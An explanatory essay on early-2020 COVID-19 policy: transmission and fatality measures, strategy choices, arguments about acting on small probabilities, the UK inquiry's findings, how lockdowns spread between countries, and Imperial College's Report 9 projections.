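# COVID-19 policy in early 2020: uncertainty, lockdown and the turn to weighing costs

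## The virus, the available measures and the phases of early 2020

The coronavirus SARS-CoV-2 causes the disease COVID-19. The first official reports of an unexplained pneumonia came from the Chinese city of Wuhan at the end of December 2019. By 29 March 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) had counted 657,140 confirmed cases and 29,957 deaths across nearly 200 countries and territories. There was no vaccine, but governments could keep people apart by isolating the sick, quarantining their contacts, closing schools and workplaces, shutting borders and, at the extreme, ordering whole populations to stay at home. By April governments had asked or ordered some 3.9 billion people, about half of humanity, to stay at home. By June most of those governments were lifting the orders, and some had begun to ask what harm each one had done.

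### How fast the virus spread, and how late the deaths came

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people one infected person infects. At an R of 2, a hundred infections lead to two hundred, then four hundred. At an R of 0.8, they lead to eighty, then sixty-four, and the outbreak dies away. A government can therefore make infections fall by getting R below 1, without stopping all transmission. The basic reproduction number, R0, is the value of R at the start, before anyone is immune or has changed their habits. Getting R below 1 requires cutting transmission by a share of more than 1 − 1/R0, which is half for an R0 of 2 and three quarters for an R0 of 4.

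R measures growth per round of infection, but how quickly hospitals fill depends on growth per day. Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges in control of Covid-19*, estimated from European data that cases doubled about every three days until distancing slowed them. At that rate, infections double ten times in thirty days, so 100 infections at the start of a month become about 100,000 (100 × 2¹⁰) by the end. A health service that doubles its beds during such growth gains only about three days. No epidemic grows this fast for long, because frightened people become more cautious and fewer people remain to infect.

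Early data from Wuhan had pointed to slower growth. *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Ferguson, Laydon and Nedjati-Gilani, 2020), the Imperial College London modelling that informed British policy that March, used an R0 of 2.4 and an average of 6.5 days between one infection and the next. Those figures imply that infections would double roughly every five days and grow a little under sixtyfold in a month, compared with a thousandfold at the faster rate.

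Pellis and colleagues argued that this speed mattered more than R0 itself for deciding when to act. Published estimates of R0 ranged from 1.4 to 6.49, partly because researchers made different assumptions about how often people passed the virus on before they felt ill. The timing of transmission also determines which measures can work. Self-isolation by the sick could be enough even with an R0 of 4, if people infect others mostly after their symptoms begin. If R0 is 2 but most transmission happens before symptoms, a smaller reduction in transmission is needed, but only restrictions on apparently healthy people can achieve it.

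Deaths are harder to miss than infections, but they occur weeks later. Wood (2021), in *Inferring UK COVID‐19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data*, compiled published estimates of a median of about five days from infection to symptoms and, in fatal cases, a mean of 18 to 20 days from symptoms to death. Among people who died in Wuhan, the onset of symptoms peaked on 23 January and daily deaths peaked 22 days later, on 14 February, according to *The epidemiological characteristics of deaths with COVID-19 in the early stage of epidemic in Wuhan, China*.

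A daily death count therefore reflects infections from about three weeks earlier. Suppose that one infection in a hundred is fatal and that ten people die today. About a thousand people caught the virus on the same day as those ten. If daily infections have doubled every three days in the three weeks since, they have doubled seven times, to about 128,000 today. The real ratio of new infections to deaths is somewhat smaller, because some patients die quickly and are over-represented among the dead while an epidemic is growing, but it is still very large.

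Case counts give earlier warning, but Pellis and colleagues put the typical delay from infection to detection at about nine days, enough time for infections to double three times. After the UK told people with symptoms to isolate on 13 March, daily confirmed cases rose roughly eightfold over the next nine days before growth slowed. Case counts also depend on who gets tested, and Wood distrusts them for this period because testing rates and criteria were changing as fast as infections.

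The delay also meant that nobody could tell from the figures in the week after a lockdown began whether it had worked. British modellers later issued weekly estimates of R, but even these described transmission two to three weeks earlier, according to *Chapter 5*, the modelling part of the UK government's review of the pandemic.

### Two fatality rates

WHO's *Estimating mortality from COVID-19* (2020) defines two measures of how deadly a virus is. The infection fatality rate (IFR) is deaths divided by all infections, including undiagnosed ones. The case fatality rate (CFR) is deaths divided by diagnosed cases.

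In a hypothetical town, 100,000 people catch the virus and 600 of them die, so the infection fatality rate (IFR) is 0.6%. Tests are scarce and hospitals keep them for the visibly ill, so doctors diagnose only 20,000 of the infections, including all 600 fatal ones. The case fatality rate (CFR) is 600 divided by 20,000, or 3%. If the town had tested more widely and found 60,000 of the infections, the CFR would have been 1%, with the same virus and the same number of deaths.

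The delay between testing positive and dying has the opposite effect, making the CFR too low. If officials calculate it when 20,000 people have tested positive and 200 have died, they get 1%, even if another 400 of those patients will die later. Early in 2020 both errors were present, and it was hard to say which was larger. WHO found crude CFRs ranging from under 0.1% in some countries to over 25% in others, differences far too large for the virus alone to explain. Seroprevalence surveys, which test blood from a sample of the population for antibodies, can estimate how many people have been infected, including those who never felt ill. These surveys take time to organise, and in March governments had almost no results from them.

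### Mitigation, suppression and elimination

Ferguson and colleagues described two strategies, mitigation and suppression. Mitigation slows the spread while accepting that many people will catch the virus. R comes down but stays above 1 at first, fewer people are in hospital at the peak, and the epidemic ends once enough people have recovered and become immune. Suppression holds R below 1, so that infections fall and stay low. *New Zealand's COVID‐19 elimination strategy* (Baker, Kvalsvig and Verrall, 2020) adds a third strategy, elimination, which means ending local spread and guarding the border against new cases.

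Sweden came closest to mitigation. It never imposed a full lockdown, and Wood interprets its restrictions as broadly aimed at mitigation. The UK also first tried to slow the spread, then turned to suppression in the second half of March. New Zealand had been following a pandemic influenza plan, also based on mitigation, until 23 March, when it committed to elimination and announced an intense lockdown from the 26th. It had just over 100 cases and no deaths at the time. Ashley Bloomfield, the Director-General of Health, explained in April that elimination meant "zero-tolerance towards new cases, rather than a goal of no new cases"; an advisory group's *Letter to the Minister Future of the Elimination Strategy* quotes the remark.

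The labels overlap. Ferguson and colleagues cite China and South Korea as examples of suppression, while Baker and colleagues count both among the places pursuing elimination. A strategy also doesn't determine which measures a country uses. Taiwan could pursue elimination without a lockdown because it started border controls, testing and contact tracing early.

The strategies differ in how they end. Mitigation ends through immunity, provided immunity lasts. Under suppression, Ferguson and colleagues expected transmission to rebound whenever restrictions eased, so they thought countries would need to keep them, perhaps on and off, until a vaccine arrived. Elimination allows ordinary life within a country as long as its border is closely managed. Baker and colleagues, who favoured elimination, judge that the alternatives would almost certainly have done far more damage, but concede that its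 net economic consequences were uncertain and extremely difficult to estimate. New Zealand therefore seems to have chosen elimination largely without a reliable estimate of its economic effects.

### Orders, advice and private caution

A lockdown is a legal order to stay at home or to close most workplaces. The term does not cover official advice to do the same things or people's own decisions to stay at home.

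The UK government issued advisory restrictions on 16 March, including household quarantine and social distancing, and imposed a mandatory lockdown on 23 March, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*. The inquiry, an independent public investigation that published its second report in November 2025, found that confusion between advice and binding law undermined trust and compliance, and in some cases left the police practically unable to enforce the rules.

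Private caution is the hardest of these to see, because no official announces it. Ferguson and colleagues thought it highly likely that people would change their behaviour a good deal without any order, and they called their scenario of no controls and no change in behaviour unlikely. Such caution affects how much benefit or harm can be attributed to a lockdown. If most customers had already stopped going to restaurants by the day an order closed them, the order prevented fewer infections and destroyed less business than a comparison with normal life would suggest.

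### What nobody knew in January

A casino running a roulette wheel faces risk because it knows the odds but not where the ball will land. Under deep uncertainty, the odds themselves are unknown or disputed. Health ministers faced deep uncertainty about most of what they wanted to know in January 2020.

Chinese scientists had sequenced the first genome of the virus by 3 January, and it was public by the 10th, which let laboratories elsewhere start on a diagnostic test. The genome was about 80% similar to that of the virus behind SARS, a severe respiratory disease that had spread internationally in 2003. Planners could use SARS as an analogy, but it was a poor one in some respects because the new virus, unlike the SARS virus, turned out to spread before symptoms appeared.

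On 23 January WHO's Emergency Committee, the outside experts who advise on declaring an international emergency, heard a preliminary R0 estimate of 1.4 to 2.5. Over five rounds of infection, one case becomes about five at the lower figure and nearly a hundred at the upper. The committee also heard that 25% of confirmed cases were severe, though, as with any early CFR, the total number of infections was unknown. The extent of human-to-human transmission was "still not clear". The committee's chairman, Didier Houssin, told reporters that members were sharply divided, with half in favour of a declaration, as Down To Earth reported in *'Neither severity, source nor extent of virus' transmission completely known yet'* (2020). On 30 January the committee agreed that the outbreak now met the criteria for an international emergency, in a statement reproduced by UNFPA China, the local office of the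 United Nations Population Fund.

British medical and scientific advisers later listed the questions that had been open at the outset, in the UK government's *Chapter 1*, on the virus itself. The ones that mattered most for policy were these:

- How severe was the disease? Doctors could describe the patients who reached hospital, but not how many infected people never did.
- Did people without symptoms spread it? If many did, isolating the sick could not hold R below 1. As late as 2 April Singanayagam and Zambon (2020), in *Are asymptomatic people with COVID-19 infectious?*, were still assessing the evidence for England's public health agency, in the ninth version of their paper.
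- Did infection leave people immune, and for how long? Immunity to the seasonal coronaviruses fades, which suggested that people might catch this one twice. Mitigation depended on the answer.
- Would there be a vaccine? Research on earlier coronaviruses had already picked out a promising target, the spike protein on the surface of the virus. But in March Ferguson and colleagues still expected a wait of at least 12 to 18 months, with no guarantee that the first vaccines would work well. The UK approved one in December.
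- What would each measure do? Much of the evidence came from influenza, some of it from American cities in 1918, and the effect of any measure turned on how people would respond to it.

Modellers had to assign a value to each of these to run their models, and they based those values more on judgement than on measurement. Whether such ignorance is a reason to act at once or to wait and learn is a question for theories of choice as much as for epidemiology.

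### The phases, January to June

| Phase | Rough dates | Landmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Watching | January to early March | China locks down Wuhan and the surrounding province from 23 January; WHO declares an international emergency on 30 January |
| Lockdown | March to mid-April | Italy locks down on 9 March, France on 17 March, the UK on 23 March; India announces its lockdown on 24 March |
| Reassessment | Mid-April to May | Austria and Denmark begin to reopen in mid-April, New Zealand on 28 April, France on 11 May |
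| Weighing of costs | May and June, and after | Governments and economists estimate what particular measures cost and what they gained |

The phases overlapped, and countries went through them differently. Italy ordered its national lockdown when it had 7,375 confirmed cases and 366 deaths, and India when it had 434 confirmed cases. Sweden skipped the second phase. Costs had drawn attention before May. On 16 March, Ferguson and colleagues wrote of the enormous social and economic costs of suppression, but left them out of their analysis to concentrate on whether suppression was feasible.

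One explanation is that governments locked down because they did not know how dangerous the virus was, and began to weigh the drawbacks once they had a better idea. This explanation can be tested, because it requires estimates of the threat to have narrowed before policies changed, and officials to have changed policy for that reason. In the same weeks, infections were falling and hospitals had free beds again in much of Europe, the closures were becoming expensive, and people were tired of staying at home. Any of these could have led a government to change policy even if it had learned nothing new about the virus.

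## January and February 2020: acting on a small chance of disaster

Some scientists were alarmed weeks before WHO declared an emergency. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at the University of Edinburgh, had been very concerned about Wuhan since about 8 January, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Day 10 Transcript* (2023). On 21 January he emailed Jeremy Farrar, then director of the Wellcome Trust, a large funder of medical research. In an email that month he warned of a "very significant likelihood of this going global" and urged planning, according to the Inquiry's *16 October 2023* (2023), another record of the same hearing.

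The British government's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) held a precautionary meeting on 22 January, according to the *Minutes of the Precautionary SAGE meeting, regarding Wuhan Coronavirus (WN-CoV)* (2020). Around the same time Jonathan Van-Tam, a deputy chief medical officer, raised "serious" concerns with his superior, Chris Whitty. Whitty later told the inquiry that he had not believed there was enough evidence to act at that point, as Lott-Lavigna reported for openDemocracy. The strength of this defence depends on what acting would have meant, because closing schools requires much stronger evidence than ordering more tests.

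Anyone following the news in late January could find support for either view. On 24 January, the day after the Wuhan lockdown began, *The Lancet* published a study comparing the outbreak with the 1918 influenza. On the same day its editor, Richard Horton, warned on Twitter against media overreaction and described the virus as having "moderate transmissibility and relatively low pathogenicity". The journalist Tom Chivers recalled both in an April 2020 essay for UnHerd. (Horton has since accused the government of "rewriting history" by using the tweet in its own defence.)

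The Wuhan lockdown was ambiguous too. It suggested that the illness was serious, since a government doesn't seal off a large city over a minor one, but it might also have worked and left other countries with little to deal with. On one day in the first week of February, the official Chinese count stood at 24,324 cases, 3,887 of them new. That 19% daily rise would double the total in four days if it continued, and the true figures were probably higher because Wuhan's hospitals could test only the sickest patients.

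### Taiwan and Denmark

Taiwan's government called a crisis meeting in December 2019, on the day it learned of an epidemic in Wuhan. In late February 2020, when people were already falling ill in Lombardy, Danish health authorities were still reluctant to warn against ski trips to the Italian Alps. *Risk, Uncertainty, and COVID-19 Strategies*, a spring 2020 essay in Quillette, compares the two responses and suggests that memory may explain the difference. People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can recall an example. Taiwan had lived through SARS in 2003, while Denmark's only recent epidemics were yearly influenza.

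The explanation is plausible, but a comparison of two countries is weak evidence for it. SARS began in mainland China, so people there had at least as much to remember, yet the same essay mentions early attempts by Chinese authorities to suppress information about the new virus. Taiwan also has far closer travel links with China than Denmark does, so its officials had reason to expect cases sooner even without remembering SARS. And SARS may have affected Taiwan less through memory than through the plans and procedures that officials wrote afterwards.

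The two decisions also differed in cost. A crisis meeting costs almost nothing, whereas a travel warning costs airlines and holidaymakers money and annoys a friendly government. But the Danes had two more months of evidence. It would help to count the crisis meetings Taiwan called between 2003 and 2019 over outbreaks that came to nothing, to see whether its readiness was good judgement or a lucky bias. A high count would not necessarily be a criticism, because frequent meetings cost little and may be necessary for an early start when an outbreak turns out to be serious.

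### A failure, but not of prediction

In April 2020 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argued that the failures of January and February had little to do with forecasting. His essay, Slate Star Codex's *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction*, was mainly an attack on the American press and the experts it relied on, but the argument applies equally to governments. It can be set out as follows:

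1. In mid-February the best forecasters thought a disaster on this scale unlikely.
2. They were doing about as well as anyone could with the information they had.
3. A small chance of a very large loss is reason enough to prepare.
4. Officials and journalists mostly did not prepare, and some mocked the people who did.
5. Their failure therefore lay in how they acted under uncertainty and not in what they predicted.

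For the first two steps, Alexander relies on two groups of forecasters, superforecasters and investors. Superforecasters are the top performers in forecasting tournaments run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. On 20 February they put the chance of 200,000 or more coronavirus cases a month later at only 3%, and the world then passed that number. Investors had pushed American shares to a record on 12 February and did not sell heavily until the middle of March.

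Alexander uses a survey he once ran on an internet forum about probabilistic reasoning to show that people with similar beliefs can make different decisions. Many regular users had paid to have their brains frozen after death in the hope of later revival. On average, they gave the procedure a 12% chance of working, compared with 15% in a control group with no interest in it. Those who paid thought a 12% chance of living again was worth the price, while the others seem to have treated anything well below 50% as a no.

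Alexander believes that officials and journalists did something similar with the virus, acting as if there were no danger until they had proof. He recalls people saying there was no reason to panic because the United States had only ten cases, which he compares to staying calm about an asteroid because it is still several weeks away. He traces part of the habit to medicine, where doctors treat an unproven remedy as one that doesn't work. He thinks this rule is defensible in ordinary times, because doctors who trusted common sense have killed patients, but bad in an emergency.

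The people he praises were not especially good forecasters either. The journalist Kelsey Piper wrongly predicted on 6 February that the virus "likely won't be a nightmare pandemic", but she said that one was still possible and rightly urged readers to stock up on food and supplies.

One weakness in the first step is that the superforecasters were asked about the number of cases by a certain date, so a pandemic that took two months to reach 200,000 would have counted as a "no". Their 3% was not an estimate of the chance of a pandemic, or of how many people one would kill. When Alexander discusses what officials should have done, he instead uses 10 or 20%, because he thinks nobody who had watched Wuhan could seriously have gone lower. He may well be right, but this is his own estimate, and it is several times the forecasters' figure.

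### What a 5% chance is worth

Whether the difference matters depends on the proposed action. Suppose, with invented figures, that an outbreak abroad has a 5% chance of becoming a pandemic that would kill 200,000 people in a country. The expected number of deaths is 0.05 × 200,000, or 10,000. If the government would spend up to £2 million to prevent one death, the expected loss is £20 billion.

Preparation would prevent only part of this expected loss of £20 billion. If ordering tests and protective equipment early cost £1 billion and would prevent a tenth of the deaths in a pandemic, the expected benefit would be a tenth of £20 billion, or £2 billion, twice the cost. The 20,000 lives saved if the pandemic came are worth £40 billion on these figures, so the order would be worth placing at any probability above 2.5%.

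Suppose that banning gatherings and closing venues in February would cost £20 billion and prevent half the deaths. If the pandemic came, these measures would save 100,000 lives, worth £200 billion, so they break even at a probability of 10%. A government that put the chance of a pandemic at 5% should buy the tests but leave venues open, while one that put it at 15% should also ban gatherings and close venues.

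Alexander doesn't separate cheap preparations from restrictions. He holds that officials told the chance was 10 or 20% would have found quarantine and social distancing worthwhile, and that the press should have told readers in February that "you should definitely stop large gatherings". On the invented figures, that advice is sound at 10 or 20% but not at 3%. The argument is therefore much stronger for cheap preparations, which many countries turned out to lack, than for restrictions. A stockpile also keeps some of its value if the threat passes, whereas cancelling a month of theatre would then have achieved nothing.

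Chivers, who largely agreed with Alexander, got a rougher rule from the superforecaster Tom Liptay: "you don't prepare for your 50% outcome, you prepare for the 95% outcome". The rule is easier to remember than a calculation, but anyone who followed it literally would ignore a catastrophe with a 3% chance, because 97% of outcomes are better. Liptay probably meant it less literally. He thought forecasts early in the outbreak should have ranged from very few American deaths to millions.

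### Alarms that faded

The obvious reply to Alexander is that there had been many such alarms. In an account published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), Farrar recalls two he had seen up close. SARS frightened doctors everywhere but was over in six months, after 774 deaths. The next year a bird flu in Vietnam killed roughly 60% of the people it infected, but infected no more than about 100. Swine flu, Ebola and Zika followed, and none shut down the world economy. An official who predicted each time that the outbreak would stay manageable would have had an excellent record by the end of 2019.

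But five alarms are too few to justify much confidence. A crude rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record before taking the proportion. With no catastrophes in five alarms, it gives the sixth a 1/7 chance of catastrophe, or about 14%. The rule wrongly treats all outbreaks as alike, and a longer record would include the influenza pandemics of 1918, the 1950s and the 1960s. Still, five alarms that faded are compatible with the 10 or 20% chance that Alexander had in mind.

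The outbreaks also faded for specific reasons. Farrar explains that SARS did not pass readily between people and that isolating those with symptoms was enough to stop it. Anyone who expected the new virus to fade in the same way was assuming that it spread like SARS, which was still one of the main open questions.

A government that responds to every alarm will spend money on many false ones. In principle, the calculation above already includes that spending. If a government spends £1 billion on each of twenty alarms, and each has a 5% chance of being real, it spends £20 billion and can expect to save £40 billion worth of lives in the one that is real. But the calculation leaves out the trust lost after nineteen false alarms, which may lead people to ignore the twentieth. Overreaction can also be expensive. Farrar cites an estimate that SARS cost around $40 billion, more than $50 million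 for each death, and most of that was presumably lost travel and trade rather than medical care.

Alexander's best answer to this is the example of Zeynep Tufekci, a sociologist who urged Americans in February to prepare for the coronavirus. In 2014 she had given the same warning about Ebola, quoting an official projection of a million cases by the end of that year, but there were about 30,000. He doesn't count this against her, partly because she had said only that the outbreak might be very bad, and partly because warnings like hers may have helped to contain it. But if a successful warning looks the same afterwards as a false alarm, it is hard to tell whether a country reacts to too many alarms or too few.

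Chivers also suggests that officials and journalists may have understood the odds but kept quiet because they had bosses to please and reputations to protect. Someone who publicly takes every 10% danger seriously will look foolish nine times out of ten. If this is what happened, teaching them about probability would have changed little, and it would have helped more to stop punishing people for reasonable warnings that didn't come true.

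### Were better forecasts possible?

Alexander asks why he and his readers did not publicly predict the pandemic if it was so easy to foresee. Chivers likewise points out that hindsight makes whatever happened look inevitable. He also looks back at his first article on the subject, published in January under the headline "China's coronavirus will not be the next Black Death", and concludes that the claim was true but committed him to almost nothing.

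Specialists found forecasting hard even in the middle of March. On the 16th and 17th, the University of Massachusetts asked 18 virologists and epidemiologists how many confirmed cases the United States would have by 29 March. Their average answer was 20,000, but the actual number was 122,653. Only three of the experts had given a worst-case estimate that high. This is a little unfair as a test of how well they understood the epidemic, because confirmed cases also depend on how fast a country expands its testing.

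The warnings are harder to reconcile with Alexander's second step. Woolhouse's emails date from January, so hindsight cannot have affected them. Graham Medley, an infectious disease modeller who co-chaired the group that ran the epidemic models for SAGE, told the inquiry that the extent of the epidemic "became very clear during February". He said it was "no secret" by the end of the month that the National Health Service would be overwhelmed (BBC, *February warning Covid could swamp NHS, inquiry told*). Medley was speaking more than three years later, so hindsight may have affected his account. Still, some epidemiologists seem to have been much more pessimistic in late February than the superforecasters were on the 20th.

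By late February, better forecasts than the market's were probably available, at least to people inside government. Medley's group was the government's own source of epidemic modelling, so ministers didn't have to work out which of the many people on Twitter was right. A fair test of expert warnings would also count the experts who sent equally worried emails about Zika, since one can always find somebody who was right. Alexander's account fits January better, because the experts disagreed and the case for preparing rested on the size of the possible loss.

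### The lost month

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry reached a similar conclusion in the findings it published in November 2025. It accepted that monitoring the virus was a reasonable response at first, but not that uncertainty could excuse inaction as February went on. In *Module 2 Report*, her statement on the findings, Heather Hallett, the retired judge who chairs the inquiry, calls February 2020 "a lost month." She says the government should have moved faster once scientific advisers had learned that the virus was causing far more serious illness in China than the official figures showed, and that it had spread beyond China.

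Her findings support Alexander on one point in particular: all four UK governments knew that disaster was possible and did little about it. They had it in writing that up to 80% of the population would catch the virus in the reasonable worst case, a scenario that planners use to decide what to be ready for.

Other findings fit his account less well. Boris Johnson, the prime minister, did not chair a meeting of COBRA, the government's emergency committee, until 2 March, and neither COBRA nor the cabinet met during the February half-term holiday. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry partly attributed Johnson's lack of urgency to "his optimism that it would amount to nothing", as The Doctor, the magazine of the British Medical Association, reported. This was a simple failure of prediction. The inquiry also blames misleading assurances from the health department and a widespread belief that the country was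 well prepared. A minister who thinks the tests and equipment are already in place has no reason to order more, even if he reasons well about small probabilities.

Four years earlier, in May 2021, the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response had also called February 2020 a lost month, in which too many countries chose to wait and see. WHO had convened the panel to review the global response, under the former leaders Helen Clark of New Zealand and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf of Liberia. The panel also thought that the outbreak had probably met the criteria for an international emergency by 22 January, eight days before WHO declared one.

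Ignorance of the virus alone does not easily explain why governments locked down. They knew less in February than in March, and most of them did less. Taiwan had acted in December, when it knew even less. Governments that knew little had responded with a crisis meeting, with monitoring, or by going a week without a cabinet meeting, so something besides ignorance must have changed before governments began ordering people to stay at home.

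## March 2020: how forecasts, hospitals and imitation led to lockdown

Northern Italy first showed other European governments what the virus could do to hospitals like their own. Lombardy is one of the richest regions in Europe, but by early March its intensive care units were running out of beds. On 6 March the Italian society of intensive care doctors published advice on choosing between patients, which allowed for an age limit on admission to intensive care. Three days later Italy locked down the whole country.

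Until then, many people had believed only China could impose a lockdown. Neil Ferguson, who led the Imperial College modelling, told The Times in December 2020 that he and his colleagues had thought Europe could not get away with one, until Italy did. Hallett's *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance* calls the British decision remarkable because none of the UK's four governments had anticipated or planned for a mandatory lockdown.

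Other countries soon followed Italy. WHO called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March, and France locked down on the 17th. California issued the first statewide stay-at-home order in the United States on 19 March, and some 40 states had orders by early April. Britain locked down on 23 March, days after most other European nations, as the Associated Press (2025) noted. On the evening of 24 March, the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, gave 1.3 billion people about four hours' notice of a lockdown.

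### Did governments copy one another?

Within two weeks in March, about 80% of the countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted the same four measures, although their epidemics, populations and hospitals differed widely. Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues tested whether a country's own situation or its neighbours' decisions better predicted when it adopted the measures (*Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries*, 2020).

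The study covered 36 countries from 15 January to 30 March, using dates from the University of Oxford's tracker of government measures. It included nationwide school closures, workplace closures, bans on public events, limits on movement and public information campaigns. Its statistical model counts days from each country's first confirmed case. For each day, it estimates how likely a country that has not yet adopted a measure is to do so, based on factors including its wealth, age structure, hospital beds and deaths, and the number of countries in its region that have already adopted the measure.

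Each earlier adoption in the region raised a country's daily rate of adoption by about 32% (95% confidence interval 13 to 54%). A country with five earlier adopters in its region would be about four times as likely to act on a given day as a country with none (1.32⁵ ≈ 4). A country's own death rate from the virus predicted very little about when it acted. Stronger democracies acted more slowly but responded more to their neighbours.

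Sebhatu and colleagues conclude that governments followed the lead of others, and that some may have locked down too early or too late as a result. But local need may have mattered more than this suggests. Countries with more hospital beds moved more slowly and densely populated ones faster, as one would expect if governments were considering their own risks. Reported deaths are also a poor measure of need. They reflect infections from about three weeks earlier, so a government that waited for its own deaths to rise would have acted far too late.

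Timing is another problem, because the model measures time from a different date in each country, while the number of neighbours with restrictions rose everywhere in mid-March. Anything else that alarmed all of Europe that week, such as the news from Lombardy, could therefore be mistaken for the influence of neighbours. Sebhatu and colleagues checked one such event, WHO's announcement of 11 March, and their main results did not change. But the announcement overlapped so closely with the neighbours' decisions that their effects are hard to separate in the data.

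Copying can also be a sensible way to learn. Austrian ministers who saw Lombardy's hospitals fill up learned what could happen in Austria's, and they also learned that Italians would obey an order to stay at home. Sebhatu and colleagues leave it to future research to distinguish this kind of learning from a wish not to look slow to act. Either could explain India's lockdown at 434 confirmed cases.

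### What Report 9 calculated

Imperial College published the best-known forecast of the pandemic, *Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), on 16 March. Italy and several of its neighbours had already acted by then, so the report cannot explain their decisions, but it had more influence in Britain. It adapted a simulation from earlier work on pandemic influenza. Each person in the model lives in a household, may attend a school or workplace, and meets others in the community. About a third of transmission in the model happens at home, a third in schools and workplaces, and a third elsewhere.

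Besides the R0 of 2.4, the most important inputs were about severity. The team used Chinese data to estimate an IFR of 0.9% (range 0.4% to 1.4%), rising from 0.002% in children under ten to 9.3% in people over 80. Of every 1,000 people infected, 44 would need a hospital bed, and about 13 of those would need intensive care. Half the patients in intensive care would die, and deaths outside intensive care would bring the total to nine.

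The team also had to guess how many people would comply. They assumed that 70% of people with symptoms would isolate for a week, that half of households would quarantine for two weeks when a member fell ill, and that 75% of people over 70 would follow advice to reduce their contacts.

The results below are for Great Britain at an R0 of 2.4. The suppression figures cover two years and assume that distancing begins when intensive care units diagnose 100 new cases in a week.

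| Scenario | Deaths | Peak need for intensive care, relative to about 5,000 beds |
|---|---|---|
| No measures and no change in behaviour | 510,000 | Over 30 times |
| Best mitigation: isolation, household quarantine, distancing by over-70s | About 250,000 | At least 8 times |
| Suppression with schools open: isolation, household quarantine, distancing by everyone | 87,000 | About twice |
| Suppression with schools and universities closed as well | 13,000 | About a third |

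Stricter measures did not always save more lives. Adding school closures to the best three-month mitigation package reduced the projected share of deaths avoided from 49% to about 29%. With schools closed, fewer people caught the virus during the three months, so fewer were immune when the measures ended, and a larger second wave followed. Because strong but short measures could impose heavy restrictions and still end in a large second wave, a country had to choose between letting the epidemic run its course more slowly and holding it down until a vaccine arrived.

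Ferguson and colleagues estimated that suppressing the epidemic would require distancing for at least two thirds of the time until a vaccine was available, which might take 18 months or more. They called suppression the only viable strategy, but were not at all certain that it would succeed in the long term, because no country had tried anything so disruptive for so long.

The suppression package was also milder than the measures Britain imposed a week later. "Social distancing of the entire population" meant cutting contacts at work by 25% and contacts outside home, school and work by 75%. The paper distinguishes this from a complete lockdown that stops people going to work, which it did not simulate. It also found that banning mass gatherings would have little effect. Event bans were nevertheless among the most widespread measures in the OECD, so governments were evidently not just implementing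 Imperial's results.

Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon later released files for reproducing the tables as *CovidSim Report 9*. The files received a certificate from CODECHECK, a scheme for checking that published code produces the published results. The certificate is some reassurance about the programming, but it doesn't show whether the inputs were right.

### Why 510,000 was not a prediction

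The figures of 510,000 British and 2.2 million American deaths are for a scenario in which no government acts and people go on meeting as before, even as hospitals overflow. Ferguson and colleagues thought this scenario unlikely and used it as a baseline for comparing policies. The much lower death toll of the first wave therefore doesn't refute the figures, and the difference between the two isn't the number of lives that lockdown saved.

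Simple multiplication accounts for much of the figure. If 81% of about 65 million people catch the virus and 0.9% of those infected die, that makes about 475,000 deaths. The full simulation gave 510,000. This total did not include extra deaths from hospitals being too full to treat people, so in that respect it was too low.

British officials already had a similar figure. A planning document written while advice on countermeasures was still being prepared, and later published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), puts deaths in the reasonable worst case at 525,000. The Cabinet Office's *Reasonable worst-case planning scenario, 29 March 2020* (2020) cautions in a note against interpreting the results as a forecast of what is most likely to happen.

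The model did not account for voluntary caution, as Ferguson repeated to the inquiry in 2023 (UnHerd, 2023). This is a weakness when the model is used to choose a policy. The case for suppression rested mainly on the finding that, even with the best mitigation, patients would need at least eight times the available intensive care beds. If frightened people had cut their contacts sharply as the wards filled, the peak would have been lower, but the paper does not estimate by how much.

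Uncertainty about the fatality rate mattered less. Ferguson and colleagues found that the ranking of policies hardly changed for an infection fatality rate between 0.25% and 1%. Mitigation would have fit within hospital capacity only if hospital need had been about an eighth of their estimate. A minister could therefore be very unsure how deadly the virus was and still be fairly confident that hospitals would be overwhelmed.

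### Britain, 13 to 23 March

Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer, recalled in evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that when Downing Street was looking at the figures around 12 March, there had been only 590 reported cases and 10 deaths. He thought people had been unable to picture how much exponential growth would increase such small numbers.

The numbers were also out of date. On 10 March the government's scientific advisers had placed Britain four to five weeks behind Italy. On 13 March, according to *SAGE 15 minutes* (2020), they recognised that data were reaching the modellers five to seven days late and that there were more cases than they had thought. With a delay that long, the data would understate infections by a factor of two to three if infections doubled every five days, and by a factor of three to five if they doubled every three days, as Pellis and colleagues estimated.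 Britain turned out to be about two weeks behind Italy. Italy had reported 366 deaths by 8 March, the day before its national lockdown, and Britain had reported 335 by 23 March.

Even with the new information, the advisers still expected broadly the same time to the peak. According to *SAGE 15 minutes*, they favoured household isolation and distancing by the elderly and vulnerable "soon", but saw no strong scientific grounds to hasten or delay either. This advice on timing was reasonable under mitigation, because measures that start too early end before the peak. But the strategy was about to change to suppression, under which every day of growth matters.

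Hospital capacity was the main reason for the change. Ferguson and colleagues say that they concluded only "in the last few days" that mitigation would overwhelm the health service. Experience in Italy and Britain had doubled the estimate of how many patients would need intensive care, and the National Health Service (NHS) had become more certain of how many beds it could add. Officials already expected many deaths. A government paper, written when they expected a peak between mid-May and mid-June and since published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, had estimated that a package of isolation and distancing would reduce deaths by 35 to 50%. Even a 50% reduction from the worst case of 525,000 would leave more than 260,000 deaths.

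On 16 March the government's emergency committee heard that there were 35 confirmed deaths, another 20 not yet announced, and 55 patients in intensive care, according to meeting records published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). The records cite the NHS capacity model as the basis for further action. A rough calculation shows why. Going from 55 patients to 5,000 takes six and a half doublings, which is about 20 days at the faster rate of growth and 33 at the slower. New restrictions take two to three weeks to affect hospital numbers, so if the faster rate was right, the government had almost no time left.

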